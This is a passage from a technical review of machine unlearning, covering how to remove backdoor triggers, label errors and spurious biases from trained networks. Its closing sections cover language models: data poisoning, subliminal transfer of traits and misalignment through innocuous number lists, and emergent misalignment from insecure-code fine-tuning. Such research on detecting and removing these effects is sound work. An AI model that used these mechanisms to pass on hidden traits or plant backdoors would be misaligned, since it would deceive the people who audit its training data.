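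The claim is true of only some errors. A method that can only remove what the model has learned may still be the best choice for a backdoor trigger, particularly if the remaining data contain many poisoned samples. But it's a poor choice for a pair of classes that annotators confused about half the time.

### How memorisation affects difficulty

Zhao and colleagues studied how the forget set itself affects the difficulty of removal. They aimed to match a retrained network and had no undiscovered bad samples to deal with. They scored each method by

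ToW = (1 − Δ_forget) · (1 − Δ_retain) · (1 − Δ_test),

where each Δ is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained networks on one set of data. A perfect match scores 1, and differences of 10, 2 and 3 percentage points give 0.86.

One experiment used three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with low, medium and high memorisation scores. Most unlearning methods scored lower as memorisation rose. A network retrained without highly memorised images gives many of them different labels from the original network, so an unlearning method has more to change.

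Some methods train the network on random labels for the forget set, including SalUn, which changes only the parameters with the largest gradients on that set. These methods sharply reduce accuracy on the forget set. The drop matches that from retraining for memorised images but is too large for ordinary ones. The methods also did especially badly when the network represented forget and retain images in similar ways. Training the network to mislabel one image probably changes its predictions for similar images too.

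The best approach on CIFAR-10 was to leave barely memorised images alone, fine-tune for moderately memorised ones and use SalUn for highly memorised ones. Zhao and colleagues combined these in a procedure called RUM, which splits a mixed forget set by memorisation and handles each part in turn. RUM scored 0.965, while fine-tuning for the whole set at once scored 0.849. Splitting the set at random and fine-tuning for each part lowered the score to 0.712, so the benefit came from grouping images with similar levels of memorisation. A measure based on the network's confidence, which takes less computation, worked about as well as the memorisation score.

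RUM would leave the 500 photographs with the yellow square alone, because their memorisation scores are near zero, and the trigger would survive.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts that unlearning is harder in networks trained on data with strong shared features, because removing one sample's influence disturbs many others. Memorised details are easier to separate. Zhao and colleagues' apparently contrary finding probably concerns a different difficulty. A memorised image requires a larger change to the network, but a shared pattern is harder to change without side effects.

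### What the forget set alone cannot determine

Gradient ascent and NPO need only the trained network and the forget set, so they can be used when the rest of the training data is no longer available. But Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that no method with only these inputs can match retraining in every case.

Suppose a classifier stores only one number, the smallest training value with a "yes" label. One dataset has "yes" values at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 9. Both produce the same classifier, which stores 3. Deleting the sample at 3 and retraining would give 4 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An unlearning method that receives only the stored number and the deleted sample doesn't have enough information to compute the correct value.

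The theorem extends this argument to methods with random outputs. Let N now be the number of datasets that produce the same model but lead to clearly different models after the same deletion. Let u be the largest allowed chance that the unlearning method, when asked to delete nothing, moves the model by nearly half the distance between those outcomes. If retraining is deterministic, the tolerance ε must satisfy

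ε ≥ max{ log N + log(1 − u)/γ, log((N − 1)/N)/γ − log u }, with γ = (α − 1)/α.

Here ε is the upper limit on the Rényi divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, and α > 1 is the order of the divergence. With N = 2, α = 2 and u = 0.01, ε must be at least 3.2. This minimum grows without limit as u approaches zero, so a method that reliably leaves the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete can't also guarantee a close match to retraining.

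Radić and colleagues found such collisions for medians and for support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. For the version of support vector machines they studied, the two correct answers can be arbitrarily far apart even when only one sample is deleted.

A classifier that memorised its whole training set would not have this problem, because a removal method could recover the remaining data from it. Radić and colleagues therefore also calculated how much a model has to memorise to support deletion. For threshold classifiers like the one above, with 1,000 training values chosen from a million possible ones, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits of information about the data. To support deleting any 100 samples, the model would need to keep on the order of 1,000 bits.

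The theorem rules out a guarantee that gradient ascent will work for every dataset and deletion request. A particular neural network may well have memorised enough for gradient ascent to carry out the deletion in question. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use other data, such as SSD and Potion, which estimate importance on the training data, and REM, which trains on all of it.

### Newer rivals

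Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, avoid the forget set by saving one extra piece of information from training. Their method, RELOAD, stores the gradient of the loss on all the training data. Subtracting the gradient on the retain set then gives the gradient on the deleted samples:

∇L(forget set) = ∇L(all training data) − ∇L(retain set).

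RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the parameters it scores as most specific to the forget set, and fine-tunes on the retain set. In an experiment with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected data even when only ten of the images had been identified.

That is surprising, because RELOAD finishes by training on the other 90 poisoned images. Perhaps 90 were too few to teach the trigger again, in which case RELOAD might fail against a larger attack. Bad Teacher, which had failed in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, did better on poisoned CIFAR-100 images but required much more computation. The methods also differ in which parameters they change. SSD weakens those to which the forget set is unusually sensitive, while RELOAD resets those with an unusually small gradient on the forget set, on the theory that they already fit it well.

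Mozafari and colleagues' method, CUTS, needs none of the original training data. The engineer has to know the type of error, and recreates it on a small set of new images, for example by adding the same mark and wrong label. Brief training on these images makes the network's error worse and changes its parameters from θ to θ_proxy. CUTS then moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − a · (θ_proxy − θ),

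where a sets the size of the correction. On the CLIP network with 60% random labels, CUTS raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%. Moving the parameters in a random direction had almost no effect.

To score trigger removal, Mozafari and colleagues multiplied clean accuracy by the share of poisoned images on which the attack failed. CUTS averaged 90.3% on this measure, compared with 94.5% for a network never trained on the poison and 54.5% for Potion. Potion was at a disadvantage because it had to work without the training data it normally uses to estimate importance. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, Potion removed the trigger but reduced clean accuracy to about 10%.

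CUTS depends heavily on pretraining. On a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 40% random labels, it raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 65.8%, while a network trained on the clean samples reached 87.4%. On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling errors, CUTS gained 2.8 points, while fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images gained 5.2. If an engineer can get a small set of reliable labels, fine-tuning on them may be a better way to handle labelling errors.

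### From the error to a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. A trial with a planted error of the same kind can then show whether the method works on a particular network.

| Bad samples found | Regularity | Method to try first | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any | Retraining | No bad samples remain in the data | A full training run |
| All | Low or medium: wrong labels | Fine-tuning on the retain set | On CLIP with 60% random labels, fine-tuning on correct labels recovered most of the lost accuracy; networks trained from scratch recovered less (Mozafari and colleagues) | Often a few epochs instead of hundreds (Santana and Cordeiro) |
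| Some | Low: random wrong labels | REM, or example-tied dropout if training has not begun | Dropout works without a forget set; both tested on planted errors (Schoepf and colleagues) | REM: about 11% of training time; dropout: about 2 points of clean accuracy |
| Some | Medium: two classes confused | REM; retraining if most have been found | REM tested on a mild swap; retraining improves steadily as more samples are found (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*) | About 11% of training time, or a full run |
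| Some, even 10% | High: one trigger | Potion | 93.7% of the accuracy that full removal would give on patched images (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup) | About 8% of retraining time and 1.4 points of clean accuracy |
| Unknown share | Unknown | REM | 81.2% on corrupted inputs, averaged over three errors, in half-sized networks | About 11% of training time, plus access to all the training data |
| No training data available | Known type of error | CUTS on a pretrained network; fine-tuning if correct labels are available and the error is in the labels | Strong on CLIP, weak on networks trained from scratch (Mozafari and colleagues) | A short training run on new images |

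## Removing a bias

The photographs with the yellow square had wrong labels, so whoever found them knew what to delete. A network can also learn a harmful pattern from samples that are all labelled correctly, and then there is no faulty sample to delete. Waterbirds, a dataset that researchers built to study this problem, contains pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, most of them in front of a matching background of land or water. A network trained on it learns to rely partly on the background, and may then mistake a duck in a field for a landbird.

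### Spurious correlation and worst-group accuracy

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, define a spurious correlation as a correlation between two variables that are not causally related. Such a correlation can still be useful. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't change the light, but the relationship is stable. A correlation becomes a problem when it fails for some of the inputs the network will receive, or when relying on it is unfair to people.

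Average accuracy can hide the problem. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups by label and background (or whatever the other attribute is), and report the accuracy of the group that does worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of Acc(y, a) over all labels y and attributes a.

The table's group sizes for the Waterbirds training data come from *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026). The accuracies are for two invented networks. Network A uses only the background, and network B also uses the bird.

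| Group | Pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% | 97% |
| Average over all pictures | 4,795 | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 60% |

The group sizes also show why a bias has no obvious forget set. Deleting every picture that fits the pattern would remove 4,555 pictures and leave 240, which show landbirds only on water and waterbirds only on land. The usual reference for pattern-level removal is a network retrained without the source samples, but here that network would learn the reverse bias. A network trained on equal numbers from each group is a better reference.

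### Deleting the samples that hurt the worst group

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) look for the training samples that most harm predictions for the groups with the highest loss. They start from datamodel weights, which estimate how much each training sample helps or hurts the prediction on another image. They obtain these weights with little computation, from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on half of the data. The method then has three steps.

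1. Take a small validation set with group labels, and average the weights within each group. This gives τ(g)ᵢ, the effect of training sample i on group g.
2. Combine the groups into one score for each training sample, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss ℓ_g:

   Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) · τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g).

3. Delete every sample with a negative score and retrain.

The main test was to classify faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, as young or old. The training set had 40,000 portraits of young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men. Balancing the groups by deletion would have meant removing 30,000 portraits. Jain and colleagues removed about 10,000 and raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.7% to 75.6%. Deleting portraits at random was less effective.

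The table compares their method with two ways of balancing the groups, on this task and three others. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the contradictions contain more negation words. All figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Chosen deletions | Balanced by deletion | Balanced by resampling |
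|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 56.7 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 68.4 |

Deleting chosen samples did at least as well as balancing in all four cases, and it didn't require group labels for the training data. On the age task, though, resampling reached the same accuracy without shrinking the dataset.

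Some of what looked like bias on that task was mislabelling. The lowest-scoring portraits included people labelled "young" with grey hair and people labelled "old" with bushy eyebrows. Jain and colleagues found many labelling errors among them, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Deleting all the portraits in five such categories raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%.

A version of the method needs no group labels. It looks for validation images whose predictions depend on different training samples than those for the other images, and treats them as a group. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 81.0%. On ImageNet, the same analysis revealed biases that nobody had labelled, including one related to coat colour in red wolves.

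### Choosing samples or changing proportions

Balancing often does nearly as well as deletion, so the benefit of deletion may come mostly from changing the proportions of the groups. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) compared networks trained on several different selections of the Waterbirds training data, each containing 10% of it.

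| Training data | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| 10% with the lowest standard difficulty scores | 39.9% | 93.9% |
| 10% chosen by their method | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| 10% with equal groups, chosen at random | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The method trains two networks. The first gives increasing weight to easily learned samples, so it learns the background and little else. The second learns what the first doesn't capture. Samples on which the first network does badly probably conflict with the background, and the method keeps as many of these as it can. It fills the remaining places according to how difficult each sample was for the second network.

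On Waterbirds, knowing the groups and choosing at random within them worked as well as careful selection. A selection of 10% of the data contains about 480 pictures, and only 240 in the whole collection show a bird that conflicts with its background, so the selection could raise their share from 5% to as much as half. Careful selection mattered more on a collection of coloured digits, where 99.5% of the samples fitted the bias. It reached 83.4%, while equal groups chosen at random reached 71.7%, with large differences between runs.

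The random 10% did worse than the full dataset because random deletion leaves the correlation unchanged and reduces the number of rare samples. Keeping only "easy" samples did even worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found in *DROP* that methods for shrinking a dataset to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

### When a few samples carry most of a bias

Some biases come mostly from a small number of samples. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after drawing a line through the middle of 100 images from one class, 2% of that class. They then drew the same line on test images of another class. The network assigned nearly all of these test images to the first class when the 100 training images were the hardest of their class to learn, but misclassified almost none when the training images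 were the easiest.

A similar experiment with text gave an equally large difference. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 of the 191,504 sentence pairs in the training data, choosing only pairs labelled as contradictions. They then measured accuracy on pairs with other labels that also had "never" added. Accuracy was 67.4% when no training pairs had been changed, 55.2% when the easiest 100 had been changed and 1.0% when the hardest 100 had been changed.

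This is probably because a network can fit an easy image using the object itself. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network relied on the line for only the first few epochs. A hard image leaves a large error that the line can reduce, so the network keeps using the line.

This makes it possible to remove a weak bias with few deletions. In another experiment, some of the men in the training portraits wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network tended to classify women with glasses as men. Deleting the hardest tenth of the portraits of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy for these women, while deleting up to 97% of the easiest ones didn't help. As with the patch trigger, a high discovery rate can be useless if the search misses the samples that matter.

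The network doesn't have to know which men wear glasses for this to work. In these data, portraits with glasses were spread evenly from easy to hard, so deleting the hardest samples of each class also removed the harmful ones. With a strong correlation this fails, because the shortcut makes the samples that fit it easy. Fazla and Hashemi prove a version of this for a simplified model of very wide networks. Let α be the share of samples that fit the correlation, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious feature and the true one. If

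β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

then early in training every sample that fits the correlation has an expected loss below log 2, the loss of a coin toss, and every sample that conflicts with it has a loss above log 2. The strength of the true feature makes no difference to which side a sample falls on. Someone who deleted the "hardest" pictures from Waterbirds would mostly delete landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the rare pictures that counteract the bias.

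When the correlation is strong, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and delete the hardest samples only from the groups that fit the bias. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%. But they also equalised the two classes, which means removing at least 2,569 of the 4,795 pictures, and part of the improvement probably comes from this balancing.

A network can also learn a rare correlation from a handful of samples. Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern, either a small shape or random noise, to between one and a few thousand correctly labelled images of one class. With three such images among 50,000 or more, the strongest noise pattern noticeably raised the probability of that class on unseen images. Accuracy on images with an added pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Retraining without the marked images would remove the correlation,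 since no other image carried the pattern. But two deletion methods that need less computation, incremental retraining and group influence functions, were not effective.

### When the remaining data restore it

A strong correlation survives most partial deletions. In the Waterbirds training data, 98.4% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds. Deleting a random half of the landbirds on land lowers this only to 96.9%, and deleting 90% lowers it to 86%. An engineer would have to delete 3,442 of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land to reach 50%. Adding a few thousand pictures of waterbirds on land would also balance the proportions without losing data, if such pictures can be found.

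The same problem affects methods that change a trained network. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a network retrained on the retain set as its standard for how useful a network should be after unlearning. When the goal is to remove a bias, the fairness of that retrained network depends on which samples were put in the forget set. If ducks in the retained data still appear almost only on water, fine-tuning on that data still rewards the network for using the background.

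Small groups make the problem worse when some of the data are corrupted. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an adversary who may replace a random share α of the training samples with anything at all. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the classifier makes a favourable decision. If P₀ is the smaller group's share of the data, there are learning problems in which every learning method risks an increase in unfairness on the order of

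α / P₀,

up to the maximum of 1, however many samples it receives. The adversary can sometimes do this without lowering accuracy. Ignoring constants, corrupting 1% of the data gives an increase of about 2 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, and 20 points if the smaller group is 5% of the data.

Counting samples helps to explain the formula. In a dataset of 50,000, a group of 5% has 2,500 members. If an adversary uses 500 corrupted samples to imitate members of that group, they make up a sixth of the samples that appear to belong to it. In a group of 25,000, they would make up about 2%. The proof uses pairs of situations that produce identical data after the corruption but require different classifiers, so no algorithm can determine from the data which classifier is fair, however much computation it uses.

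This is a worst-case result, and an accidental bias will usually do less harm. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that suitable learning methods can keep the damage to the same order in large datasets. Given the formula, someone cleaning data has reason to search the smallest groups first, and to check fairness on data that didn't come from the suspected source of corruption.

### Correcting the trained network

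Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, avoid retraining by using counterfactual pairs. Each pair contains a sample cᵢ that fits the bias and a counterpart c̄ᵢ with the same label but the other value of the attribute, such as a blond woman and a blond man. The average difference between the network's predictions for the two measures the bias. The method then changes the parameters in one step:

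θ_new = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σᵢ [∇L(cᵢ, θ̂) − ∇L(c̄ᵢ, θ̂)].

H is the matrix of second derivatives that influence functions use. The step raises the loss on samples that fit the bias and lowers it on their counterparts. Chen and colleagues changed only the last layer and needed just a few hundred samples for CelebA and for the census data in the table.

| Task and bias | Measure | Before | After | Overall accuracy, before → after |
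|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: blond hair, gender | Worst-group accuracy | 47.4% | 87.2% | 94.9% → 93.4% |
| CelebA: attractiveness, gender | Worst-group accuracy | 40.6% | 68.2% | 77.4% → 81.0% |
| Census data: income, gender | Difference within pairs | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 85.4% → 81.9% |
| Census data: income, race | Difference within pairs | 0.0089 | 0.0013 | 84.6% → 83.8% |

The correction for blond hair took 191 seconds, while a standard method that trains for the worst group took eight hours and reached 84.4%. The results were less consistent for language models. GPT-2's score for racial stereotypes, ideally 50, worsened from 58.9 to 60.4.

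Chen and colleagues also compared pairs with deletion, using a simple classifier for the digits 3 and 8 in different colours. Undoing the influence of the most harmful training samples raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.7%. Replacing their influence with that of counterparts gave 91.2%, and using pairs from outside the training data gave 90.4% in a fraction of the time. The outside pairs are therefore useful mainly because they are faster and don't require the training data. They still require labels for the attribute, and a convincing counterpart is hard to find for a face. For CelebA, the method picks a similar portrait of someone of the other gender.

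*Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (2024) uses counterfactual examples to limit the bias that unlearning itself can introduce, for instance when deletions are spread unevenly across the data. Its loss function combines forgetting terms with ordinary training on the retain set. The paper isn't evidence that unlearning can remove a bias the network already had.

Ordinary unlearning methods can reduce a bias by accident. According to *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026), when methods meant to remove a whole class were applied to a network trained on biased data, they mainly removed the network's reliance on the shortcut. Accuracy then rose on class members that conflicted with the bias, although the network was supposed to forget them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to remove the shortcut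 deliberately. It uses the groups to decide each sample's role in unlearning, but keeps the bird's class as the label throughout.

### Shortcuts that can return

Higher worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network has lost the shortcut. To test for the shortcut, Lu and Ji found, within each class, the direction in the network's internal representation that separates the two attribute groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They tripled each test image's component along that direction and passed the result to the network's last layer. If the last layer can no longer use the shortcut, its predictions should hardly change.

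They adapted four unlearning methods to suppress the link between an attribute and the label. They compared these methods with a network retrained on balanced groups and with DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. SpuCoDogs contains mostly small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after the shortcut was amplified.

| Network | CelebA, blond hair | SpuCoDogs |
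|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 → 13.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 |
| Retrained on balanced groups | 80.6 → 77.9 | 77.4 → 75.2 |
| DFR | 81.7 → 57.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 81.8 → 46.1 | 70.6 → 34.4 |
| Adapted SCRUB | 57.2 → 24.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 |
| Adapted SalUn | 82.8 → 53.9 | 68.0 → 23.6 |
| Adapted SSD | 81.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 43.6 |

On CelebA, the balanced network and the one from adapted SSD looked equally good before amplification, but amplification lowered the balanced network's score by 3 points and the SSD network's by 48. Moving the representations in random directions had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to disturbing the networks. Probes also predicted the attribute about as well after debiasing as before.

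This is a stress test, and real images may never produce such exaggerated representations. The test also uses the true label to choose the direction, and a network that passes could still have a more complicated shortcut. Lu and Ji didn't test Chen and colleagues' method, but it leaves every layer before the last unchanged, so the shortcut must still be in the representation. DFR's losses suggest that correcting the last layer doesn't always stop the network from using the shortcut.

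Theory gives a reason to expect this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small two-layer network that learns the shortcut before the true feature. In its experiments, the network kept the shortcut after learning the true feature and stored the two in separate parts.

Training the last layer on both ordinary and amplified representations removed most of the weakness from the network that adapted NegGrad+ produced. On CelebA, however, the network's worst-group accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

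### What a debiasing claim should report

Showing that a bias has been removed requires measuring accuracy on unseen data for every group and reporting the number of test samples in each. Jain and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy for red wolves from 22.6% to 52.4%, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of red wolves, so a few photographs account for much of the change. When there are many classes, low accuracy in a group may also come from the model being weak overall. For such cases, Mulchandani and Kim count only the mistakes that the shortcut would cause, much as the interclass confusion test does.

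Gains reported in different papers are also hard to compare because their baselines differ. Ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 11.8% in Lu and Ji's experiments, 57.9% in Jain and colleagues', 74.8% in Mulchandani and Kim's, and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. The networks and training settings differed, so a gain of 30 points in one paper may still leave lower worst-group accuracy than a gain of 10 in another. Each study should train its own baseline, and a study of deletion should also compare its results with those from randomly deleting the same number of samples and from balancing the groups.

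Average accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups are weighted. On Waterbirds, Jain and colleagues weight all four groups equally, and their average rose from 83.4% to 91.5% after debiasing. Mulchandani and Kim's average, which weights the groups by their share of the original training data, fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. If birds in the field appeared against the same mix of backgrounds as in training, their debiased network would make about four times as many mistakes as before.

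## Language models that learn more than their samples say

Anyone who looks through a few hundred Waterbirds pictures can see the bias, even though every label is right. It can be harder to tell what a language model will learn from its training text. Models have learned a preference from lists of numbers, a fact from documents that never state it, and, from flawed code, a general habit of giving harmful answers. An engineer could read every sample in such a dataset and still not know which ones belong in the forget set.

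### A preference passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one language model to another through data that do not mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Give one model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that begins "You love cats", and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
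2. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student in many different wordings what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the cat far more frequently than before. In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the student still acquired the trait. The trait also passed to the student through computer code and written-out reasoning. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

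Cloud and colleagues gave a reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same parameters. In simplified form, suppose that fine-tuning has moved the teacher away from that starting point by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the number lists change with each parameter, so that the teacher's and student's outputs differ by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

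step = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

⟨Δ, step⟩ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about, and usually moves somewhat closer. It can also acquire other changes that Δ made to the teacher, such as a tendency to name cats. The argument no longer applies to a student with different starting parameters, because its J is different. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in their experiments with independently initialised models.

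Newer results show that shared starting parameters help a great deal but aren't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on lists from a teacher without the bias. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any control student, and the typical gain in probability in those runs. Pythia and OLMo are two families of small open models.

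| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
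| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains between different models are mostly small, and in Pythia the largest ones often came after such long training that the student also got worse at ordinary language. Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student wrote its own training text, and the teacher only scored it. A preference for bears passed between models in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference came in through the scores, so there was no bad document to find in the training text.

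How robust the effect is remains in dispute. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r is the width they share, and α sets the size of the correction. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect can occur without LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the measured transfer depended on the system prompt, which matters more to an auditor because a test with the wrong prompt could miss the trait almost completely. At the best rank, a student that named the wolf 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning did so 50.4% of the time afterwards when the test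 used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

Retraining without any of the teacher's lists would remove the effect, as the control students show. But it is hard to tell from the lists which ones to delete. Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not identify the animal by inspecting the data. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. These artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Where the frequencies carry the preference, the student learns it from slight differences across thousands of lists, and no individual list is bad. To find the lists to delete, the engineer would need a record of which model had written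 them.

It may be possible to detect such a trait without finding the samples. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the model's weights fixed and search for the system prompt under which the training data would be most probable. If s* is the prompt that the teacher had and s is a candidate, the expected loss is

L(s) = constant + KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)),

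averaged over the queries x. It is lowest when s equals s*. Since nobody can search all possible prompts, Hu and colleagues first optimise a prompt made of arbitrary numbers instead of words, then have the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method also worked on data that had failed to change the student, and less reliably when the experimenters had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity. It describes what a dataset teaches as a whole, so it can tell the engineer to distrust a batch of data but not which lists to remove.

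Deleting samples can even create a trait. Hu and colleagues tested their method on a technique that starts from 740,000 real preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse reply to the same request. The technique scores each pair by how much a chosen prompt, such as one describing an evil AI, would raise a model's preference for the better reply, and keeps only the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs. Training on those pairs made five models more misaligned, while training on a random selection did not. Leaving out the other 97% of the pairs caused the harm.

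Checking the student only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits can also increase in the student, so a teacher biased towards one colour may shift the student towards similar colours. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that traits mostly weakened or held steady over repeated rounds of training in which each student became the next teacher.

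### A fact that no document states

The texts about Lucy and John's house, from the meeting with data protection regulators, showed how two documents can imply a third statement. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model can combine such evidence during training. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, each giving the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.

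They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it any of the documents or letting it reason in writing. It named the correct city 56% of the time on average over the five cities and ten training runs. It could also use the fact to choose between typical foods from the right country and its neighbours, giving the right food a probability of 57%. As a control, the researchers asked about the other code names, and the model gave the same answers much less often. When they put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. This suggests that it had worked out the cities during training and was not recalling and combining the documents when asked.

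Retraining without any document that mentions City 50337 would remove the fact, because the name would mean nothing to the new model. A partial deletion might achieve very little. Exact distances from two known cities leave at most two possible locations, and a third distance usually identifies the right one. Deleting 99% of the roughly 5,000 documents about the city would leave about 50, far more than a person would need to locate it. Treutlein and colleagues did not measure how few documents a model would need.

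A search for "Paris" would miss every document about City 50337, because each gives only a distance or direction to somewhere else. Someone who already knew that City 50337 was Paris could find them easily. Another of the five tasks had no name to search for. The model was given inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and afterwards had to choose the functions from a list. It did this poorly, but better than chance.

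The coin task is the hardest case for deletion. Each document reported one flip of a biased coin, and the model had to learn how often the coin landed heads. Telling a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with 80% takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, so a single flip is very weak evidence. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues could use the probabilities a model gave to tell which of the two coins it had trained on, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Deleting a random half of the flips would leave the proportion of heads, and so what the model learns, roughly unchanged. To make an 80% coin look fair, an engineer would have to delete three quarters of the heads, even though those records are accurate.

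Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do this in situations that matter for safety, where the evidence would be messier and the inference more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far more capable than either, so that assessment is probably out of date.

### Bad advice on one subject, bad answers on others

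In emergent misalignment, the bad samples are recognisable but the damage appears elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same kind of flawed code when the requests explained that it was for teaching.

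The second control poses a problem for filtering by content. The harmful and harmless datasets contained nearly identical code and differed in what the surrounding request implied about the author's intentions, so a scanner that looked only for security flaws would flag both.

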